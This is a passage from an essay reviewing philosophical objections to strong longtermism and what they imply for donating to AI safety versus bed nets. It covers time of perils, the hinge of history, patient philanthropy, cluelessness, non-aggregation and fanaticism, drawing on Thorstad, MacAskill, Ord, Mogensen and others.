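| 20% for 2 centuries, then 1% | 80 |
| 20% for 20 centuries, then 0.01% | 150 |
| 20% for 5 centuries, then 0.01% | 4,100 |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 0.01% | 8,000 |

Thorstad accepts that a short dangerous period followed by very low risk could restore the astronomical value of reducing risk, but he doubts that we have good reason to expect one. Those who appeal to growing wisdom don't explain clearly how it would cut the risk so far and so fast. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, rich societies spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero, but the model's danger comes from consumption, whereas pessimists worry mostly about new technology. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but a small colony on Mars would do little to protect us from a superintelligent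 machine that had taken over the Earth.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside a further argument, that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage the other risks, because he says it raises too many difficult questions for one paper. That is reasonable for a paper about existential risk in general, but it leaves a large gap for anyone trying to value AI safety. If AI could make civilisation secure for good, then work that gives it good goals helps to bring about the safe period as well as helping us survive until then. People who doubt that any AI will gain that much control need another explanation for why the risk would fall, and Thorstad's criticisms of the alternatives are fairly strong.

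Readers of the forum version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, made a similar complaint. One argued that technology drives the risk, so estimating future risk without considering technology carefully is a mistake. Another objected to the assumption of constant risk. Even a risk of 0.01% a century leaves practically no chance of surviving for ten billion years, which this reader found absurd, given how far engineers reduce the failure rates of aircraft and computers. Thorstad replied that the risk would have to keep falling quickly for humanity to have any real chance of lasting indefinitely, and that people who expect this should think carefully about why it would happen.

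### Is this the most influential time?

In September 2019, the month the working paper came out, MacAskill published a blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019), that made spending on AI safety look less urgent. He pointed out that longtermism does not imply that now is the time to act. He called one time more influential than another if a longtermist would rather give an extra unit of resources to someone doing direct work at the first time than at the second. How much a person can achieve depends partly on what they know, so a dramatic period in which nobody understands what is happening may not be very influential.

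MacAskill thought two views would, if true, make the present exceptional. One is the time of perils view. The other, which he associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that people will probably build superintelligent AI this century, and its goals, or those of whoever controls it, will determine the entire future.

His main argument against both is about prior probability, the probability we should assign before looking at the evidence. If civilisation will last a million centuries, only one of them can be the most influential, so the prior for ours is one in a million. Earlier centuries may be more likely to be the most influential, but even if we consider only the first tenth of history, the prior is 1 in 100,000. MacAskill then supposed that people in an ordinary century would have a 1% chance of seeing similarly impressive evidence that theirs was special. Our evidence would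 then raise the odds about a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000. His own estimate, which he called very unstable, was between 0.1% and 1%.

MacAskill also extrapolated from the past. He argued that someone in 1600 who wanted to improve the far future would have done better to pass resources on to us, because they knew nothing of AI, population ethics or good forecasting. He thought the same was true even of someone in 1990, before people became aware of the risks from AI. He concluded that we should pass resources on too, because we probably still lack ideas of similar importance.

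Ord replied in the comments that MacAskill's argument depended mostly on its prior, and that he had chosen the wrong one. If AI fixes the world's values for good, or humanity dies out, that cannot happen again in a later century, so earlier centuries should get more of the probability. Ord used a standard rule in which the estimated chance of something that has not happened yet falls as more time passes without it. With time counted in centuries, the rule gave a 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 4,000 chance of a decisive event this century, depending on the version used. Counting in lives gave 5% or 2.5%, since about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now.

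MacAskill answered that the same rule would give the first person a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would probably follow. Ord said he would use the rule only for events that rule out later ones, or when the future population was very uncertain. He added that MacAskill's method would imply that extinction or permanent lock-in next century is almost impossible, even after updating on the evidence. Ord's argument is stronger. At the very least, a prior this disputed can't settle whether to work on AI.

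MacAskill later developed the argument in a book chapter, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2022). If a trillion trillion people are still to come, he wrote, the prior chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Andreas Mogensen, another GPI philosopher, replied in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a 2022 working paper that *Analysis* published in 2024. In the working paper, he objects that MacAskill assumes an enormous future, which the risk of extinction puts in doubt. If the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, the chance of being in the top million is 1 in 7,700. A 10% chance of that outcome makes the overall chance at least 1 in 77,000, however many people there might otherwise be.

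This correction helps the argument about extinction more than the one about AI. If AI fixes the values of a civilisation that goes on to fill the galaxy, the future population is enormous whether those values are good or bad. Ord's point is more useful for the AI argument, because a permanent lock-in can happen only once.

Mogensen also objects that MacAskill never makes clear what counts as investing. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting impartial altruists as investment, but seems to count lasting changes to a society's values as direct work. If investing just means using resources now for distant results, all longtermist spending is investment and no choice remains between investing and direct work. Training AI safety researchers could plausibly count as investment or direct work.

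### Waiting, and what AI does to the case for it

Philip Trammell, an economist at GPI, developed the financial side of this argument in a model of patient philanthropy. Most donors and governments are impatient, so they spend early and underfund later needs. A patient donor can often do more good by investing and giving later. In the simplest version of the model, waiting does more good if the investment's annual return exceeds the yearly fall in how much good a dollar can do plus the yearly risk of losing the money to a catastrophe, a hostile government or successors with other aims.

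Small differences in these rates matter a great deal over long periods. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of MacAskill's chapter gives the example of $1 growing by 5% a year to $17,000 after 200 years. If a dollar's usefulness falls by 2% a year and the risk of loss is another 2%, the net gain is about 1% a year, and waiting 200 years multiplies the good done by only about seven.

A donor in 2019 could therefore accept strong longtermism and still give nothing to AI safety, if they expected later people to have more money, better knowledge and better opportunities to improve the far future. Shivani could put her $10,000 in a long-term fund, or pay for research and for recruiting other longtermists. MacAskill, however, thought that even a 0.1% chance of living at the most influential time might justify spending significant resources as if this were that time.

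The case for waiting to spend depends on having enough time for the money to grow. At 5% a year, money takes about 14 years to double, so someone who expects decisive AI systems within 20 years has time for a fund to grow less than threefold. Rapid progress in AI since 2019 has made such short waits more plausible. The fund might also be of little use afterwards, either because an AI takeover had made it worthless or because a good outcome had made the world so rich that it hardly needed the money.

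Waiting a few years is easier to defend. Shivani's $10,000, invested at 5% a year in 2019, would have grown to about $14,000 by 2026. The delay was worthwhile if a dollar spent on AI safety in 2026 does more than about 71% as much good as one spent in 2019. That could be true because researchers can now study far more capable systems, but early work can shape a field, and new work has less time left to make a difference.

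Progress in AI also bears on MacAskill's probabilities. People who expected AI to decide the future predicted very capable systems this century, so the arrival of such systems is some evidence for their view. It is weaker evidence that AI will permanently lock in the world's values. A donor who expects AI to change a great deal without permanently settling anything can still reasonably wait to give.

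## Objections from ethics and decision theory

Several of the earliest objections to the 2019 paper came from inside the Global Priorities Institute. Andreas Mogensen wrote three working papers in 2019 that are relevant to the paper's argument. His objections would apply even if the benefits of an action lasted forever, whereas Thorstad's and Tarsney's models concern how long those benefits last.

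### From what is best to what we ought to do

Most people think that we don't always have to do what is best. They accept constraints, such as a ban on killing one innocent person to save five, and prerogatives, such as permission to put one's own children before strangers. Axiological strong longtermism could therefore be true while the deontic version is false. Greaves and MacAskill try to close the gap with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. In 2019 it ran roughly as follows:

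1. The options that are best for the very long run are enormously better overall than even the best short-run options.
2. When the stakes are very high, they tend to outweigh constraints and prerogatives, so one ought to do whatever is best.
3. So one ought to prefer the options that are best for the long run.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" supports the second premise with the example of Britain in the Second World War, when people plausibly had a duty to live frugally, leave their families and risk their lives. It argues that the stakes are high enough now too, since a middle-class person in a rich country who gave away half their income could do as much good as saving millions of lives.

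In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill limited the premise to cases with no serious constraints and only fairly minor prerogatives. This was an improvement because the 2019 wording suggested that a good enough future could justify violating people's rights. The later wording avoids that suggestion and still covers the choice of a charity or career.

Mogensen (2019), in *Staking our future*, rejects the second premise. He also argues that there may be no sound way to get from the axiological thesis to the deontic one, at least where the aim is to make future lives better rather than more numerous. His reason is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in 1984. Who exists depends on which sperm meets which egg, and almost any change in when people do things affects that. A policy that improves life in 2500 will therefore also change who is alive then. Those people will have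 better lives than the people who would otherwise have lived, but the policy won't have made any of them better off, because without it they would never have existed.

The Global Priorities Institute's summary explains the argument with an imaginary woman called Hiroko, who will be equally content whatever she chooses. She is morally permitted to have a mildly happy child rather than no child, and to have no child rather than a gloriously happy one. If she can choose among all three options, it is hard to see why she would have to have the gloriously happy child rather than a different, mildly happy one, even though the gloriously happy child would be the better choice. If she may choose the mildly happy child once, she may do so repeatedly, and the result is a mildly happy future instead of a glorious one.

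Mogensen distinguishes reasons that justify an act from reasons that require it. Saving a stranger at great risk to your own life can justify breaking an important promise, even though you had no duty to take the risk. Similarly, reasons to improve the far future may have enormous justifying strength but no requiring strength. Someone could then devote their life to improving it, and perhaps even neglect other duties, but nobody would have to. People who decline would still have their ordinary duties to those alive now.

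Greaves and MacAskill reply that this line of thought would prove too much. Governments clearly ought to fight climate change, yet most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. This is a good reply to the claim that such benefits never create duties, but it doesn't show that the duties are as strong as strong longtermism requires. In 2019 they themselves described the common-sense view as caring about the long-term future to a significant but not overwhelming degree.

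How well Mogensen's argument applies to AI safety depends on the kind of catastrophe. If AI might kill everyone, the non-identity problem doesn't affect the duty to protect people who are already alive. If AI might fill the future with miserable lives, most people would think it wrong to let that happen, even though the victims would not otherwise have existed. The argument applies best to an AI that would leave the future pleasant but far short of what it could have been. In that case, Adam, the graduate choosing a career, would be free to become a development economist. Shivani's case doesn't change, because she aims to improve the world as much as she can, whether or not she is obliged to.

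### Caring more about our nearer descendants

Greaves and MacAskill's argument also needs a rate of pure time preference close to zero. Philosophers usually reject a positive rate because they think a person's date of birth doesn't affect their moral status. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen (2019) points out that we can care more about some people without thinking that others have lower status. For example, he cares more about his wife than about strangers, but doesn't expect everyone else to care more about her too. Our ties to future generations weaken from our children to our grandchildren and beyond. He calls giving later generations less weight for this reason "discounting for kinship".

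A British or American donor is no more closely related to most children in malarial countries today than to people who will live there in 500 years, so kinship gives the donor little reason to favour today's children. Mogensen thinks the argument from kinship works better when the whole world decides together, as it might on climate change or risks from AI. Everyone in the next generation is a child of someone in the present one, so humanity as a whole can have reason to favour the next generation.

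Even then, Mogensen limits the discount, because a distant descendant should not count for less than a living stranger. At 1.5% a year, one person now would count for as much as 1,710 people 500 years from now, which he considers an excessive degree of clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight of future people should never fall below 1/500. Applied to the 2019 estimate, this minimum weight would reduce the 100,000 lives Shivani saves through AI safety to 200 at worst, compared with about three through bed nets. Mogensen accepts that concern for a large enough future population could still outweigh concern for people today, and that people today may have to make very great sacrifices for it.

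Floris (2026) considers the more radical view that distant future people do not have equal moral status. He argues that this is incompatible with strong longtermism but compatible with the moderate view that the long-term future is one key moral priority among others.

### Too little evidence to choose

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) compares two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to seriously ill children at about $7,500 each, such as a day as Batman's sidekick for a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes mosquito nets at about $4.50 each and saves a young child's life for around $4,500. It seems obvious that the Against Malaria Foundation does more good.

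Mogensen replies that saving a life is better than granting a wish only if all else is equal, and over the long run it isn't. Saving children may raise the population, or lower it, because parents have fewer children when they expect them to survive. A larger population may damage the environment or produce more inventions. Foreign donors who pay for nets may also affect local politics. All of this could slightly change the risk of human extinction. With 10¹⁵ future lives at stake, an increase in that risk of 3 in a quadrillion, which is too small for anyone to measure, would cancel the benefit of the three lives saved by spending $10,000 on nets.

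The standard advice is to estimate all these effects as well as possible and choose the option with the highest expected value. Greaves had discussed this response in her earlier work on cluelessness and thought it "may in the end be the correct one" (quoted in Lewis 2023, *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, a blog post). Mogensen calls the response naive because our evidence doesn't support a single probability for each outcome. He suggests representing a reasonable person's beliefs by a set of probability assignments, one for each way the evidence can reasonably be weighed.

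Under the *maximality rule*, an option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every reasonable assignment of probabilities. If even one such assignment makes granting sick children's wishes better than distributing bed nets, a donor who cares only about doing the most good may do either.

A well-known defect of the maximality rule is that it can let you pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose you think the chance of rain is anywhere between 30% and 70%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and costs you $10 if it rains, and another does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5. But each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in that range, so if you are offered them one after the other, the rule lets you refuse both. Mogensen knows this, but thinks the rival rules have problems at least as bad. One requires people to act as if the most pessimistic estimate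 for each option were correct.

Mogensen expects the same to hold for work on existential risk, including risk from AI, because there is no good evidence that it achieves its ultimate aim and little prospect of getting any. He is inclined to believe effective altruists' usual conclusions, but can't find a decision theory that supports them without playing down how uncertain we are. Jim Buhler (2025) complains in a forum post, *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness*, that even Mogensen plays down this uncertainty.

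Greaves and MacAskill devote a section of the 2021 paper to cluelessness. They consider the worry that we resemble longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force because they had no idea how much science would matter. Greaves and MacAskill reply that decision-makers can allow for unknown considerations by including a category for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of". Discovering such a consideration later might change their decision, as any new evidence might, but the original decision could still have been reasonable.

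On imprecise probabilities, "The Case for Strong Longtermism" argues that no reasonable set would include an assignment on which AI safety work saves only 0.001 lives per $100. It concedes that this is less clear than the claim that nobody should adopt that figure as a single best estimate. The reply also doesn't address the possibility that the work does harm. Mogensen's argument requires only one reasonable assignment on which it does, for instance by speeding up dangerous systems or giving their developers false confidence. The best guess may plausibly be that the work does more good than harm, but it is harder to show that no reasonable person could think otherwise.

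"The Case for Strong Longtermism" also discusses ambiguity aversion, a preference for gambles with known odds, which seems to favour bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill think this preference is irrational, and add that an altruist who had it should care about ambiguity in how the world goes, not in how much difference they make. For example, an urn might contain an unknown mix of red and black balls, and someone might already hold a ticket that pays $100 if the next ball drawn is red. A second ticket that pays $100 on black is itself a gamble with unknown odds, but buying it guarantees a total payout of $100. Similarly, the risk of extinction is already very unclear, so work to reduce it need not make the world's prospects more ambiguous.

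If Mogensen is right, we have no grounds for ranking AI safety and bed nets in either order, or for ranking bed nets above almost anything else. His argument therefore gives critics no reason to prefer global health. AI safety may even have a slight advantage, since it at least aims at the long-run effects that matter most, while bed nets influence the long run only as a side effect.

Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The paralysis argument* that people cannot avoid the problem by giving up on maximising the good, and that the problem is worse for those who believe in constraints against doing harm. Driving to the shops changes who is born, and some of those people will cause or suffer terrible things. If avoiding harm matters more than doing good, the unforeseeable harms and benefits no longer cancel out, and we should try to do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill find this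 absurd, and think the most promising response is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to do good, with a long-term focus.

### Who counts, and whether small benefits add up

Person-affecting views weaken the case for preventing extinction. Greaves and MacAskill argue that these views do not weaken the case for giving AI good goals, because doing so would improve life for a population that exists either way. They add that the argument works even for people who expect the future to be bad on balance, since making it less bad would still be worthwhile.

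Whether this works depends on the version of the view. Suppose one future has 10 billion people at a well-being level of 5 and another has 10 billion different people at level 8. "Narrow" person-affecting views treat the two as incomparable because they contain different people. "Wide" views match each person in one future with a person in the other and compare the pairs, so they rank the second future as better. Greaves and MacAskill reject narrow views as implausible for this reason, and few people would disagree.

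To satisfy people with person-affecting views, Greaves and MacAskill have to rely on improving the lives of a population that will exist anyway, but Mogensen says we may have no duty to make those improvements. If they rely on preventing extinction instead, they need the contested claim that it is good to create additional happy people. Someone who holds a wide person-affecting view and accepts Mogensen's argument could agree that steering AI towards good goals is the best thing to do but deny that anybody has to do it.

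A separate objection concerns adding up benefits across people. Many philosophers think it would be wrong to let one person die in order to give lollipops to any number of others. One reason is that nobody experiences the sum of those small pleasures. *Non-aggregationists* conclude that when someone has a great deal at stake, trivial benefits to others count for nothing, however many people receive them.

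A tiny chance of saving a future person's life may be trivial, even though saving the life is not. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving Alice for certain and holding a lottery that will save one of a million other people. Although one life is saved either way, the ex ante version of non-aggregationism implies that we should save Alice, because each of the others has only a one-in-a-million chance of being saved. In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, which the Global Priorities Institute has summarised, the philosopher Emma Curran works with ex ante complaints, whose strength depends on how much an option would affect a person, discounted by the probability of that effect.

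At Mogensen's prices, about 1,000 nets save one child, so each net gives a child roughly a 1-in-1,000 chance of being saved. On the 2019 figures, Shivani's $10,000 for AI safety gives each person, present or future, a 1-in-10-billion chance, which is ten million times smaller. If small chances can't be added together, she should buy nets, or give cash to named people, who are certain to benefit.

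Greaves and MacAskill first reply that non-aggregationism can't be a view about which outcomes are *better*, because it would make "better than" cyclic, which most philosophers think is impossible. Enough broken legs may outweigh one death, enough sprained ankles may outweigh the broken legs, and so on down to headaches, yet no number of headaches outweighs the death. If they are right, the objection would count only against the deontic thesis, not against axiological strong longtermism.

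Greaves and MacAskill again reply that the objection would prove too much. A soldier in the Second World War, a voter and someone cutting their carbon emissions each give any other individual a tiny expected benefit, but people have a duty to act in at least some such cases. In 2021 they conceded in a footnote that none of these examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people. That difference is important because Shivani's money could go to people who are ill now.

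Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues that strong longtermism conflicts with a range of these views, including moderate ones that let fairly large benefits add up but not small ones. Heikkinen finds the conflict in two kinds of choice. The first is between meeting the most urgent need of someone alive now and setting up something that will reliably bring smaller benefits to many people over a long period. The second is between giving a few people a guaranteed benefit now and creating a very small chance of a significant benefit in the future, for example by funding AI safety.

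The objection is much weaker for governments. The precautions that Shulman and Thornley propose would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. That gives the average American about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being saved, which is not far from the chance that a bed net saves a child's life. A non-aggregationist could therefore support large public programmes against catastrophe, perhaps including AI safety, while denying that an individual donor should prefer them to bed nets.

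### Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. They imagine a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let 1,000 people die. It seems at least permissible to save the 1,000.

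Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain this intuition. Someone who is risk-averse about how well the world goes should care *more* about preventing catastrophes, just as cautious people buy insurance. Only risk aversion about one's own impact favours the safe option, and Greaves and MacAskill think this is an odd attitude for an altruist. If the aim is to help others, it shouldn't matter much who makes the difference.

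A critic could instead look for a decision theory that gives less weight to tiny probabilities. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in 2020 that every such theory has serious drawbacks. Their argument uses a series of options. The first is certain to save 1,000 lives, the second has a 99.9% chance of saving a million, and each later option has a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more. Each step looks like an improvement, but if the probability falls by a thousandth of its value each time, it reaches one in a trillion after about 27,600 steps. Someone who accepts every step must be a fanatic, unless they deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Rejecting a step means holding that no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a very slight fall in the chance of winning it, a view Beckstead and Thomas call "timidity". Greaves and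 MacAskill report that Beckstead and Thomas show timidity leads to extreme risk aversion in some cases and makes the value of an option depend on things it cannot affect.

This shows that avoiding fanaticism has serious drawbacks, not that fanaticism is correct. Greaves and MacAskill conclude "tentatively" that fanaticism does not undermine their argument, and note that research on the alternatives had barely begun.

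Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the probabilities in their examples aren't that small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. Their 1-in-100,000 figure for $1 billion of AI safety work is ten times larger, though Shivani's share of it is only 1 in 10 billion. Their closest everyday case is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which reduces the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people wear seat belts for that reason.

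So AI safety is less exposed to the objection than most longtermist projects, provided that the 2019 or 2021 estimates are roughly right. On Tarsney's more pessimistic assumptions, nearly all the value depended on scenarios with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. It would also be strange to judge Shivani's gift separately from everyone else's. If 100,000 people each gave $10,000, they would together buy the full 1-in-100,000 reduction. A rule that let each of them ignore their own gift because it was so unlikely to make a difference would lead the group to turn down a reduction it had good reason to buy.

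### An attack from outside

In late 2020, Vaden Masrani (2020) published a long blog post objecting both to the 2019 paper's argument and to what might happen if people believed it.

Masrani mainly objects that Greaves and MacAskill compare two very different kinds of number. The estimate for bed nets comes from careful measurement, while the one for AI safety, he says, comes from "arbitrary numbers pulled out of thin air". Putting both into the same formula makes them look equally trustworthy. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill expressed some sympathy with this kind of objection and called for more research on the key quantities, but insisted that some estimates are still unreasonable. They are right that a lack of data doesn't make every guess equally good. Governments, for example, have to decide how much to spend on preventing nuclear war without any record of how often one destroys civilisation.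 Still, Masrani is right that a ratio of 100,000 lives to three looks much more precise than the evidence behind it.

Masrani also argues that the expected size of the future is undefined rather than vast, because there are infinitely many possible futures and proportions in an infinite collection can depend on how it is ordered. For example, half the balls in an endless row seem to be black if the colors alternate, but two-thirds seem to be black if the same balls are rearranged so that two black ones follow each white one. This objection fails because it would apply equally to estimates that Masrani accepts. There are also infinitely many possible futures in which a particular child receives a bed net, yet he accepts GiveWell's estimates of how many such children survive. Forecasters sort futures into a few groups, such as those in which the child lives and those in which it dies, and assign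 a probability to each group. Longtermists can do the same with survival and extinction, and although their probabilities may be poor, this isn't because the number of possible futures is infinite.

Masrani's remaining objections are about social effects. He feared that donors would abandon malaria and malnutrition, that anyone could defeat the case for any charity by inventing large enough numbers, and that longtermism might destroy the effective altruism movement. He also read Greaves and MacAskill's statement that we can often "simply ignore" the first 100 or even 1,000 years as permission to treat people however we like in the meantime. They had offered it as a way to find the best option, not as permission to hurt anyone, but they had also written that high stakes tend to outweigh constraints, so his worry had some basis. In 2021 they stated that they do not think near-term benefits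 are small in absolute terms, and they limited their claim about duty to choices that involve no serious constraints.

Masrani adds that "the present moves with us, while the future never arrives". If every generation prioritizes the period after the next thousand years, nobody's present problems ever get priority. This is a good objection to a fund that keeps waiting for a better opportunity. It is less persuasive against AI safety work, which aims to prevent a catastrophe that could happen within the lifetimes of people alive today.
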